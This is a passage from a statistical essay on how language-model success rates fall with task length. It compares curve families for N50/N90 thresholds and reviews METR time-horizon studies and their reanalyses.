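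*A model of errors in transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) attributes errors to noise that accumulates inside the model. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a vector, a long list of numbers that determines the choice. Raju and Netrapalli compare this vector with the one an error-free model would compute. They assume that the real model chooses a wrong token when the length of the difference between the two vectors exceeds a threshold τ. A run succeeds if this length stays below τ throughout the output.

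This largest difference can point in q directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. Raju and Netrapalli assume that its component in each direction follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σc, where c is the length of the task. The squared length of the difference, divided by σ²c², then has a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom. The success rate is the probability that this quantity is below τ²/(σ²c²). With r defined as qσ²/τ², this gives

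S(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ is the lower incomplete gamma function and Γ the ordinary gamma function. The curve has two parameters, the noise rate r and the number of directions q. For q = 2 it simplifies to 1 - e^(-1/(rc²)).

The standard deviation grows in proportion to c because the same kinds of token recur in these tasks. If the model gives slightly too much weight to a certain digit, it repeats that error every time the digit appears, and the errors add up instead of partly cancelling. Unrelated errors would make the standard deviation grow only with the square root of c. Raju and Netrapalli found that this alternative fits the data about as well, but with larger values of q that are harder to interpret. The fits therefore don't show how the errors accumulate.

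The predictions differ most from those of Hou and colleagues for lists longer than N50. Here are three curves scaled to the same N50, with the example values β₀ = 0.1% and α = 1.05 for the double-exponential curve and q = 2 for the incomplete-gamma curve:

| Size relative to N50 | Geometric | Double-exponential | Incomplete-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 91% | 94% |
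| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | below 0.1% | 16% |
| 4 | 6% | below 0.1% | 4% |

Both alternatives have a much smaller threshold ratio than the geometric model. At twice N50, however, 20 runs would almost certainly include a success under the incomplete-gamma curve and almost certainly include none under the double-exponential one. At very large sizes, the incomplete-gamma curve falls only as c^(-q). (The paper gives the exponent as -2q when the standard deviation is proportional to c, but this doesn't follow from its formula.)

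Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including arithmetic, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used about 200,000 prompts, usually 200 for each model at each problem size, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning enabled. The formula fitted well for list reversal, except that it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. It also fitted well for a chain of calculations in which each result is multiplied by one number and added to another.

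The paper reports systematic deviations from the formula in some other cases and a complete failure in one. It attributes that failure to additional effects, and the formula worked on a modified problem designed to avoid them. This is a reasonable way to investigate a failure, but the need to modify the problem means the formula isn't a safe default for a new task.

According to Raju and Netrapalli, (1-r)^l, where l is the output length, doesn't fit the data well. Their formula has two free parameters instead of one, so we would expect it to fit somewhat better anyway. Comparing it with the Weibull curve, which also has two, would show more clearly whether their account of accumulating noise adds anything.

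Shan and colleagues looked for such noise inside the models. When models had to give the count immediately, median accuracy across 12 comparison groups on 1,000-token passages was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for 20. A geometric curve through the ten-record result would give 70% for three and 9% for 20.

When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, its internal state at each record contained some information about how many records had come before, but the states for neighbouring counts overlapped. A simple classifier using that state identified the record's position among ten only 46% of the time, compared with 98% when the model listed the records one by one in its reasoning. Without reasoning, the model also has to combine information from all the records at once when it answers. Neighbouring counts were harder to tell apart at larger totals, mainly because their average internal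 states were closer together.

These measurements are more direct evidence of noise than a fitted curve is, and they suggest why reasoning helps. Listing the records replaces one noisy estimate with a series of steps that are each quite reliable, which makes the rough formula (1-γ)^N plausible for a passage of fixed length. But counting requires a single total, while marking a list of sums requires a separate verdict on each one. Noise in the total may therefore explain steep counting curves without explaining errors in separate verdicts.

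### Did reasoning collapse on long puzzles?

Researchers argued about steep curves in 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and was almost zero beyond a certain size. The study calls this a "complete accuracy collapse" and concludes that the models had not learned a general way to solve such problems.

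One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n - 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate of 0.1% per move would produce these success rates:

| Disks | Moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
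| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

This looks like a collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks, although the model is as reliable on the last move as on the first. An evaluator has to plot success against the number of moves to tell whether the error rate rises. A small sample can also make a low success rate look like zero. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 samples per puzzle size, and a model with a true success rate of 2% would fail all 25 about 60% of the time.

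Sinha and colleagues argue that the models fail in execution, because they follow the right plan for many moves before making a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that accumulating noise, rather than a collapse of reasoning, could explain the failures. Their formula predicts a smooth decline in accuracy and fits several tasks well, which makes it less likely that models suddenly lose an ability at a particular task size.

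But neither argument accounts for everything Shojaee and colleagues found. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to use fewer reasoning tokens, even though they were well below their token limits. Giving them an explicit algorithm did not help. Execution errors could explain why, since a model can be given every step and still carry one out incorrectly. The drop in reasoning is harder to explain as accumulated noise. If a model cuts its reasoning short on large puzzles, its error rate per move may rise abruptly, and a curve fitted to smaller puzzles would then overestimate its success on larger ones.

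## When some prompts are harder than others

Success can also fall more slowly than the geometric model predicts, even if that model holds exactly for every prompt. This happens when the error rate varies between prompts of the same size (*difficulty spread*).

Suppose half of the lists contain only easy sums, with an error rate of 0.2% per check, and the other half contain only hard ones, with an error rate of 1.8%. The average error rate is 1%, and the geometric model with p = 0.01 predicts a success rate of 1.8% on lists of 400 sums. The actual rate is 22%, because the language model gets 45% of the easy lists right and almost none of the hard ones.

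Most of the hard lists fail early. Among lists still flawless after 100 sums, 83% are easy, so the chance that the next verdict is wrong has dropped from 1% to just under 0.5%. An evaluator who sees only the pooled results will see the hazard fall, even though it is constant within each list. Survival analysis calls this kind of variation *frailty*, a term from research on human mortality. The frailest members of a population tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even if nobody's own risk does.

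### An example with a simple formula

Error rates are more likely to vary continuously than to take just two values. Suppose they follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution, which also has a mean of 1%. Half of the lists then have an error rate below 0.7%, and one in ten has an error rate above 2.3%. The density of this distribution is 99(1-p)^98, so the average success rate is

S(N) = ∫ (1-p)^N × 99(1-p)^98 dp = 99/(99+N)

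with the integral running from 0 to 1.

| Size | With difficulty spread | Every list at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 66.4% | 60.5% |
| 100 | 49.7% | 36.6% |
| 200 | 33.1% | 13.4% |
| 500 | 16.5% | 0.7% |

The spread in error rates raises N50 from 69 to 99 and N90 from 10.5 to 11. N90 barely changes because the success rate for short lists is close to 1 - N × (mean p), no matter how the error rates vary around their mean. At larger sizes, easy lists raise the average success rate more than hard ones lower it, so spread never lowers the success rate for a given mean error rate.

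The pooled hazard at check n, the chance of an error there if all earlier checks were right, is 1/(99+n). It falls from 1% at the first check to 0.5% at check 101 and 0.33% at check 201. A Weibull curve through the success rates at 50 and 200 checks has a shape k of 0.72, which people would usually take for a hazard that falls as the model works through the list.

The formula 99/(99+N) is also a log-logistic curve with b = 1. METR's curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about as steep, which is what we would expect if each task had a constant hazard but the hazard differed between tasks.

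### Do agents become more reliable as a task goes on?

In *Peto's Paradox and the Future of AI Agents*, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Peto's paradox is that whales don't get cancer far more often than people, although they have many more cells in which it could start. One explanation is that large animals have evolved better error correction, and Hamilton wanted to know whether AI agents show anything similar on long tasks.

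The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model and for the humans in METR's data, at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took the values below 1 to mean that an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail later, and the lower value for humans to mean that people are better than AI models at recovering from problems. Newer models had much lower hazards overall, but k was not clearly related to model size.

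These results persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up his earlier hypothesis of a constant hazard, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a Weibull curve has an extra parameter and so always fits at least as well as an exponential one. He puts the typical value of k for agents at about 0.6.

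The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve have the same number of parameters and fit about equally well. Each was the better fit for seven language models, and an overall comparison slightly favoured the log-logistic curve. The two are nearly the same for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve on theoretical grounds and concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

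If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, its 99% horizon is 52 seconds under a constant hazard. A log-logistic curve with b = 1 gives 36 seconds, and a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives 3 seconds. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 very easy tasks to tell the two fitted curves apart at high success rates.

Hamilton's main caveat is that tasks in METR's data that take people longer also tend to be harder, so he writes of "task time/difficulty" as a single quantity. He also warns that the fits estimate two correlated parameters from limited data, especially for weak models that fail almost everything. Ord was puzzled by the result for Claude Opus 4.5. Its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon should have given it a low, human-like k, but its estimated k was similar to that of other agents.

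### Why the curve can't settle it

Zhao replied in November 2026 that the data behind these fits cannot show a falling hazard. METR's curves give one average success rate for each task length, which mixes what happens within a task with differences between tasks. Ord had mentioned this problem in a footnote to his 2025 essay, and Zhao works out exactly how much can be inferred from such a curve.

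Suppose the success rate on each task is

exp(-Z × (t/s)^k)

where t is the time a human needs and k is the same for all tasks. Z is larger for harder tasks and varies between tasks of the same length. Averaging over Z can make the overall curve flatter than the curves for individual tasks, but never steeper. The shape fitted to the average is therefore only a lower limit for k.

A fitted shape of 0.6 rules out a k of 0.5, but it is compatible with a k of 0.6, 1 or 2, each with a different distribution of Z. The hazard falls when k is 0.6, stays constant when it is 1 and rises when it is 2. All three produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and a large spread in difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, lower than most of Hamilton's values for AI agents.

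The same limit applies to log-logistic curves, with b in place of the Weibull shape. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, b is at most 1 and constant hazards can explain the curve. Otherwise, the hazard must rise at some point in the tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is almost exactly on the border, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

This also casts doubt on the comparison with humans. The human data combine people of different ability, and that extra variation could explain at least part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.6.

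A steep curve is more informative than a shallow one, because differences in difficulty between lists can't make the curve steeper if they are similar at every size. The invented results from the first section have a fitted k of 1.36, so if their lists differ in this way, the true k for a single list must be at least 1.36.

### Running the same prompt twice

Repeated runs supply the missing information. If a prompt has a constant error rate p, the chance that two independent runs of N checks both succeed is (1-p)^(2N), which is also the chance that one run of 2N checks succeeds. These chances are equal for every prompt, so their averages across prompts are equal too. Requiring both runs to succeed therefore exactly halves N50, however much the prompts vary in difficulty.

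In the Beta example, the chance that two runs of the same list both succeed is 99/(99+2N), so N50 falls from 99 for one run to 49.5 for both. If all lists were instead equally hard, and the hazard fell within each list so that the success rate for one run was still 99/(99+N), the two runs would be independent. The chance that both succeed would then be the square of that rate, and N50 would fall to 41.

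If every list follows a Weibull curve, the threshold shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k):

| Hazard within a prompt | k | Factor | N50 for two successes, if N50 is 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 | 25 |
| Constant | 1 | 2 | 49.5 |
| Rising | 2 | 1.41 | 70 |

Zhao also proves a version that doesn't depend on the Weibull form. If the average hazard up to each point never rises as the task goes on, requiring two successes cuts the threshold by at least half. A smaller reduction is evidence that the average hazard rises somewhere.

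The test works best on long lists. For lists of 50 sums, the chance that both runs succeed is 50% under one explanation of the Beta curve above and 44% under the other. For lists of 200, it is 20% and 11%. If the single-run success rate is already known, distinguishing the explanations with 80% power takes about 620 lists of 50 sums or 115 lists of 200, each run twice. An evaluator should keep these repeated lists separate from the fresh ones used to estimate N50.

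### What repeated runs show in METR's data

METR ran most tasks several times with each AI model, so Zhao could apply this method to METR's two public datasets, which have 170 and 228 tasks. None of the main analyses found a k reliably below 1 for any model. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

For the strongest models, the results suggest a rising hazard. In the older dataset, five models have a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, and the 95% interval for k lies above 1 for all five. The estimate for GPT-5 implies that requiring two successes shortens its horizon by a factor of only 1.23 (interval 1.09 to 1.45). Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes in four runs shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 on average, compared with the factor of 4 expected under a constant hazard.

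This evidence depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm:

- **Runs of the same task are independent.** If a server fault makes several runs fail together, they agree more often and k looks too high. Zhao therefore compared runs from different batches where possible, but that doesn't remove causes that persist across batches.
- **Difficulty varies equally at all task lengths.** If long tasks differ from each other more or less than short ones do, the estimate of k can be wrong in either direction.
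- **The overall curve is log-logistic.** A more flexible curve gave intervals too wide to be useful.
- **Part of a long task is like a short task.** To interpret k as a change during a task, we have to assume that the first ten minutes of an hour-long task are like a ten-minute task. METR never tested the same task at two lengths.

The results are less consistent in the newer dataset. When Zhao used all tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals for k above 1, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore much weaker than the proof that the original curves can't show a falling one. Even if k is above 1, that may be because a task's difficulty for an AI model grows faster than the time people need for it.

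### How much the estimates move

How much prompts vary in difficulty affects the thresholds as well as their interpretation. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a model from educational testing in which each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes people, plus a random deviation. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as a typical task that takes people 4.7 times as long.

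With spread this large, an 80% horizon can mean either of two things. A "typical" horizon is the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on a randomly chosen task. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. The two definitions give the same horizon at a 50% success rate.

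The Beta example shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. A list of median difficulty has the same N50 as the whole set, 99, but its N90 is 15, compared with 11 for the whole set. N50 and N90 are marginal thresholds here because S(N) is the success rate over fresh lists. That rate is also what matters to a user who doesn't know in advance whether a list is hard.

Moss's conclusion that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten is probably too strong. A METR researcher replied that METR's curve pools all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so it is already closer to the marginal definition. A statistician who works with METR reported that a similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The results probably differ in part because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates. Errors in those estimates look like differences in difficulty and make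 the marginal horizon shorter.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also estimates a difficulty for each task, but allows the relationship between difficulty and human time to be curved. In its data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

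Allowing for the flat region substantially changed the 50% horizons of six models in the 2-to-15-minute range, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. The estimates for the strongest models barely changed. On tasks left out of the fit, the new curves scored better than METR-style ones on all 12 measures, although most of the gain came from models in the middle of the range.

Their model is also consistent with the high agreement between repeated runs of the same task in METR's data. In the Beta example, two runs of the same 99-sum list agree 67% of the time, while runs of two different lists agree 50% of the time. Higher agreement on the same task is a simple sign that tasks vary in difficulty, but the evaluator also needs to know how success changes with task size to tell whether the hazard is constant.

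In *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results* (March 2026), METR compared about a dozen ways of fitting the curve. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Weibull and log-logistic curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. Log-logistic curves with the same slope for all AI models predicted best, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise.

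Two of the problems METR identified can be mistaken for a spread in difficulty because they also make the curve shallower. One is occasional failure on very easy tasks, the lapses that lower the ceiling. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The 50% horizon fell even though the model's record had improved, because the curve no longer had to be so shallow to fit a few failures on short tasks.

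The other problem is error in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times the task's true length, and that researchers' guesses are even less accurate. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40% and raised its 80% horizon by about 10%, though both figures are very uncertain. METR considers the choice of tasks more important than either problem because it often doubles or halves a horizon.

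### Testing the same list at several sizes

Human time is hardest to measure for the tasks that matter most for the strongest models. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 announcement of its larger task set, reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. The number of sums in a list, by contrast, can be counted exactly. Lists can still differ in difficulty, but an evaluator can reduce these differences by controlling how the program generates the lists.

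With counted checks, researchers can also run the experiment that Zhao says is missing, which tests the same task at several lengths with repeated runs. A program can cut a list of 200 sums after 50 or 100 lines and leave everything else unchanged. Turning an eight-hour software project into a valid one-hour version is much harder.

One way to test whether the error rate rises with length is to split each list of 100 sums into two halves and run the full list and each half as separate prompts. If the error rate is constant within each list and errors are independent, the model gets the full list right as often as it gets both halves right. In the Beta example, both rates are 49.7%. If it gets the full list right less often, the error rate rises with length. The two halves must come from the same list, because in the Beta example the model would get two unrelated lists of 50 sums both right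 only 44% of the time.

Using different halves is safer than running the first half twice. Some sums may be harder than others for a particular model, and a repeated half contains the same hard sums both times, so its two runs would agree more often than the two halves of a full list. An evaluator who compared the repeated half with the full list could mistake that agreement for a rising hazard.

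If the program records every verdict, the evaluator can also use single runs to check whether the hazard falls within each list. In the Beta example, the error rate at line 201 is 0.33% among lists with no earlier mistake, but 1% among all lists, the same as at line 1. If the hazard fell within every list, the error rate among all lists would normally fall too. The comparison is less reliable for models that make more mistakes after seeing their own errors, since this raises the error rate at later lines.

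*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) comes close to the missing experiment by measuring the hazard at each point within a long task. The model receives a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, it must write the record's number, copy a code and a random token, and add two integers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Serval tested Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, on 20 ledgers and scored the parts of each answer separately.

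The model made no mistakes numbering the records in 8,000 steps, and its error rate for copying codes and adding was roughly stable. For recognising duplicates, the hazard rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second. Differences in difficulty between ledgers can't explain this rise, because they would make the pooled hazard fall.

However, the later steps were also harder. Some duplicates repeated a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, so they could appear only late in the task. The model did not get worse at spotting codes repeated after 5 or 40 steps, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 cases before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 cases afterward, when it had seen many more codes it could confuse them with.

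Results from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, suggest that the ledgers varied in difficulty. On 11 of 20 ledgers, it either made a mistake within the first 25 steps or made none in 400, compared with only 2 ledgers for the 8B model. A mix of ledgers on which a model fails early and ledgers on which it never fails would produce a falling hazard. The difference between the two models is not significant after Serval's strictest correction for multiple comparisons, so it needs to be replicated.

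Serval's experiment can't separate difficulty from chance, though. The model always chose the most likely next token, so repeated runs of the same ledger gave almost identical results. A failure at step 20 would recur in nearly every run, whether the ledger was very hard or the model had only narrowly preferred the wrong token. All the ledgers were also the same length. An evaluator would have to run each ledger several times with random sampling, and repeat the test with shorter versions of each, to fill the gap Zhao describes.

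## Why the ratio of N50 to N90 differs between models

The ratio of N50 to N90 depends only on the shape of the success curve. If one model can handle lists three times as long as another at every success rate, both of its thresholds are three times as large and the ratio is the same. Each curve from the earlier sections therefore implies a ratio, or a range of ratios, that an evaluator can compare with the measured one.

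| Curve | Derivation of N50/N90 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 | 6.58 |
| Weibull | 6.58^(1/k), since -ln S(N) grows as N^k | 23 at k = 0.6, 2.6 at k = 2 |
| Log-logistic | 9^(1/b), since the odds of success fall from 9 to 1 | 9 at b = 1, 3 at b = 2 |
| Geometric with ceiling c | ln(c/0.5) / ln(c/0.9) | 11.9 at c = 95%, 28 at c = 92%, no N90 below c = 90% |
| Incomplete-gamma | √(x90/x50), where x50 and x90 are the median and 90th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom | 2.4 at q = 1, 1.8 at q = 2 |
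| Double-exponential | Numerical solution for β₀ = 0.1%, α = 1.05 | 1.9 |

A ceiling lowers N90 by a much larger proportion than N50. For a geometric curve with p = 0.01, a 95% ceiling lowers N50 from 69 to 64 but N90 from 10.5 to 5.4.

Real ratios can be lower than those in the table. The steep decline in Dai and Fan's repeated counting tests implies a ratio of about 1.1.

### Rankings that depend on the threshold

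Suppose three models have the same N50 of 70 but follow Weibull curves with different shapes.

| Shape k | N90 | Success on 10 checks | Success on 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 81% | 27% |
| 1 | 11 | 91% | 14% |
| 2 | 27 | 99% | 0.3% |

These models have the same N50, but at 90% reliability the third can handle lists nine times as long as the first. But Ord points out that, at the same 50% horizon, a model with a lower k succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones. Someone who can recognise a correct answer and try again might therefore prefer the first model for lists of 200.

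Two models can also rank in opposite orders on N50 and N90. A model with an N50 of 100 and a k of 0.6 has an N90 of 4.3, while one with an N50 of 50 and a k of 2 has an N90 of 19.5. The order reverses whenever the model with the higher N50 exceeds the other by a larger factor in its ratio of N50 to N90 than in its N50.

Something close to this occurred in the tests by Raju and Netrapalli. For their chain of multiplications and additions, the fitted parameters imply these thresholds, in steps of the calculation:

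| Model | q | N50 | N90 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.01 | 195 | 81 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9 | 104 | 83 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.8 | 51 | 31 | 1.7 |

Pro's N50 is almost twice Flash's, but their N90s are nearly equal. The alternative version of the formula, in which errors accumulate more slowly, gives nearly the same thresholds, with an N50 of 190 and an N90 of 79 for Pro, and 105 and 82 for Flash. A user who needs 90% reliability on this task would gain nothing from choosing Pro over Flash, although Pro is clearly better on longer calculations.

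### What a high or low ratio can reveal

A ratio well above 6.6 may mean that the model makes random slips even on tiny lists, or that some prompts are much harder than others. Retrying often fixes a random slip, but it is less likely to help with a prompt that is consistently hard for the model.

METR's agent tests strongly suggest that tasks vary in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at this length therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on each task.

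A high ratio can be misleading, as in the human data. Hamilton estimates a shape of 0.37 for people, which implies a ratio of about 160. With a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, their 90% horizon would be roughly half a minute. An individual professional is unlikely to be that unreliable on short tasks, so the shape more likely reflects the differences between people and tasks discussed earlier.

A ratio well below 6.6 suggests that the error rate per check rises as the list gets longer. The checks may interfere with each other, or the longer text may make every check harder. The model may also reach a limit, such as a cap on the length of its answer, beyond which it almost always fails.

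Causes that change the ratio in the same direction can't be told apart from the ratio alone. A constant error rate with a 95% ceiling gives a ratio of about 12, and so does a Weibull curve with k = 0.76 and no ceiling. That Weibull curve could result from a spread in difficulty or from a hazard that decreases over the course of each list.

Opposite causes can also cancel out. With the extra 5% of failures described earlier, the model from the first section has a ratio of 6.2 instead of 4, which is close to the geometric value. Other measurements can separate the causes:

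| Possible cause | Effect on ratio | Further measurement | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slips | Higher | Many runs with lists of two checks | Failures are nearly as common as on somewhat longer lists |
| Difficulty spread | Higher | Several runs of each list | Runs of the same list agree more often than runs of different lists |
| Hazard falling within a list | Higher | Position of every error | Errors become rarer further down the list, even when lists with earlier errors count |
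| Interference between checks | Lower | More checks in a prompt of fixed length | The error rate per check rises |
| Length of the text | Lower | Irrelevant text added to a fixed number of checks | The error rate per check rises |
| Cap on answer length | Lower | The same lists with a higher cap | N50 rises |

Several causes may be present at once, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others. For example, repeated runs can agree because they all hit the same cap.

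### How precisely a test can measure the ratio

If a test gives k = 1 with a standard error of 0.2, the best estimate of the ratio is 6.6. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.88/k, so its standard error is about 0.38, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 3 to 14. Converting the ends of the 95% interval for k, 0.61 and 1.39, instead gives 3.9 to 22. The two intervals differ because the ratio rises quickly as k falls. A profile likelihood for the ratio itself avoids the choice between these approximations.

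A standard error of 0.2 is realistic. If the true k is 1, the 120-run plan described earlier would give a standard error of about 0.17 and an interval for the ratio of roughly 3.6 to 12. Even with the 600 runs in the first section, the interval around the ratio of 4 is about 3.2 to 4.9.

Now suppose that a second model has an estimated k of 1.05 from a 120-run test. Its ratio would be 6.0, compared with 4.0 for the model in the first section. The difference in k is 0.31, and its standard error is

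√(0.11² + 0.17²) = 0.20

The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. An evaluator needs about 300 runs per model for 80% power to distinguish a ratio of 6.6 from one of 3.5, if they choose sizes for each model as in that plan.

For more than two models, the evaluator can test for a common slope:

1. Fit all models together, giving each its own N50 and its own slope.
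2. Fit them again with separate N50s but one shared slope.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods.

If the slopes are equal, the result has only about a 5% chance of exceeding 3.84 for two models, 9.49 for five or 16.9 for ten. This test works for both Weibull and log-logistic curves. If prompts are repeated, the evaluator should bootstrap over prompts instead. Different ceilings can also make the slopes look different, so the fits should allow for them.

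A result below the limit doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, since a small test can miss a real difference. But a shared slope may still give better predictions. In METR's comparison of fitting methods, predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the fit pulled each model's slope more strongly towards the average. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than separate ones on 11 of their 12 scores.

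With a shared slope and no ceiling, every model has the same ratio of N50 to N90, so both thresholds rank the models in the same order. This is a reasonable choice when the data can't support separate slopes, but then N90 adds no information about which model is more reliable.

A shared slope would be a mistake for the calculation task above, where the fitted q was 1.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.9 for Flash, with stated errors of 0.07 and 0.6. Real differences in shape are much easier to detect when a team tests each model many times on one narrow task, as it did there, than with METR's tasks, which vary widely in subject and difficulty.

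An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is more reliable on lists of 20 sums can test both at that length, without estimating the slope.

### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 90% horizons. If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon. For a log-logistic curve with shape parameter b, the ratio is 4^(1/b).

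Ord reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's original task suite in March 2025, a ratio of 3.9. METR's average slope on that suite corresponds to a ratio of about 5. Both ratios are slightly too high because METR mistakenly fitted its curves with a penalty on steep slopes until March 2026. The penalty generally lowered the 80% horizons and also raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

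Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, seemed to have a much larger gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. On the original suite, METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, while its 80% horizon was unremarkable. According to *How to game the METR plot*, that suite had only 14 tasks that took people between one and four hours.

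Zhao later refitted METR's data without the penalty and with somewhat different rules for including tasks and runs. On the original suite, the refit gave Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of only 132 minutes and a ratio of 4.0, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The unusual gap may therefore be due more to METR's fit than to the model.

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models. Zhao's fits to the newer suite include models released in 2026. The 80% horizons here follow from the fitted slopes:

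| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 min | 55 min | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 241 min | 42 min | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 min | 52 min | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 336 min | 68 min | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 min | 63 min | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 min | 68 min | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 min | 129 min | 8.0 |

All the ratios are above 3.1. The models also rank differently by 50% horizon than by 80% horizon. Gemini 3 Pro has the shortest 50% horizon in the table but a longer 80% horizon than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and nearly the same 80% horizon.

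These differences are weak evidence of a stable property of each model, because Zhao gives no uncertainty intervals for the slopes and the ratios change when the tasks do. Among the four leading models that Zhao fitted on both suites, GPT-5 had the lowest ratio on the original suite, at 3.5, and the highest on the newer one, at 5.7.

The high ratio for Opus 4.6 comes largely from the few failures on short tasks described in the previous section. Without them, METR's fit gives a ratio below 4.5. The 50% horizon also depends heavily on a few long tasks. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered it from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of machine learning research problems. When METR asked, the model's developer, Anthropic, said it had not trained on these problems.

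The measurements become less reliable for stronger models. GPT-5.2's 50% horizon is about 17 hours, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable. METR added that warning in May 2026, along with a result for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

For some other benchmarks, METR assumes the ratio instead of measuring it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) explains that a single overall score can't determine both the horizon and the slope, so METR uses the average slope from its original suite. An 80% horizon calculated this way would be a fifth of the 50% horizon, regardless of how reliable the model is on short tasks.

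### Why N99 needs its own measurement

Even an exact N50 and N90 don't determine N99. Here are three curves that pass through the thresholds in the first section, an N50 of 100 and an N90 of 25:

| Curve | N99 |
|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 1.36 | 4.4 |
| Log-logistic, b = 1.58 | 5.5 |
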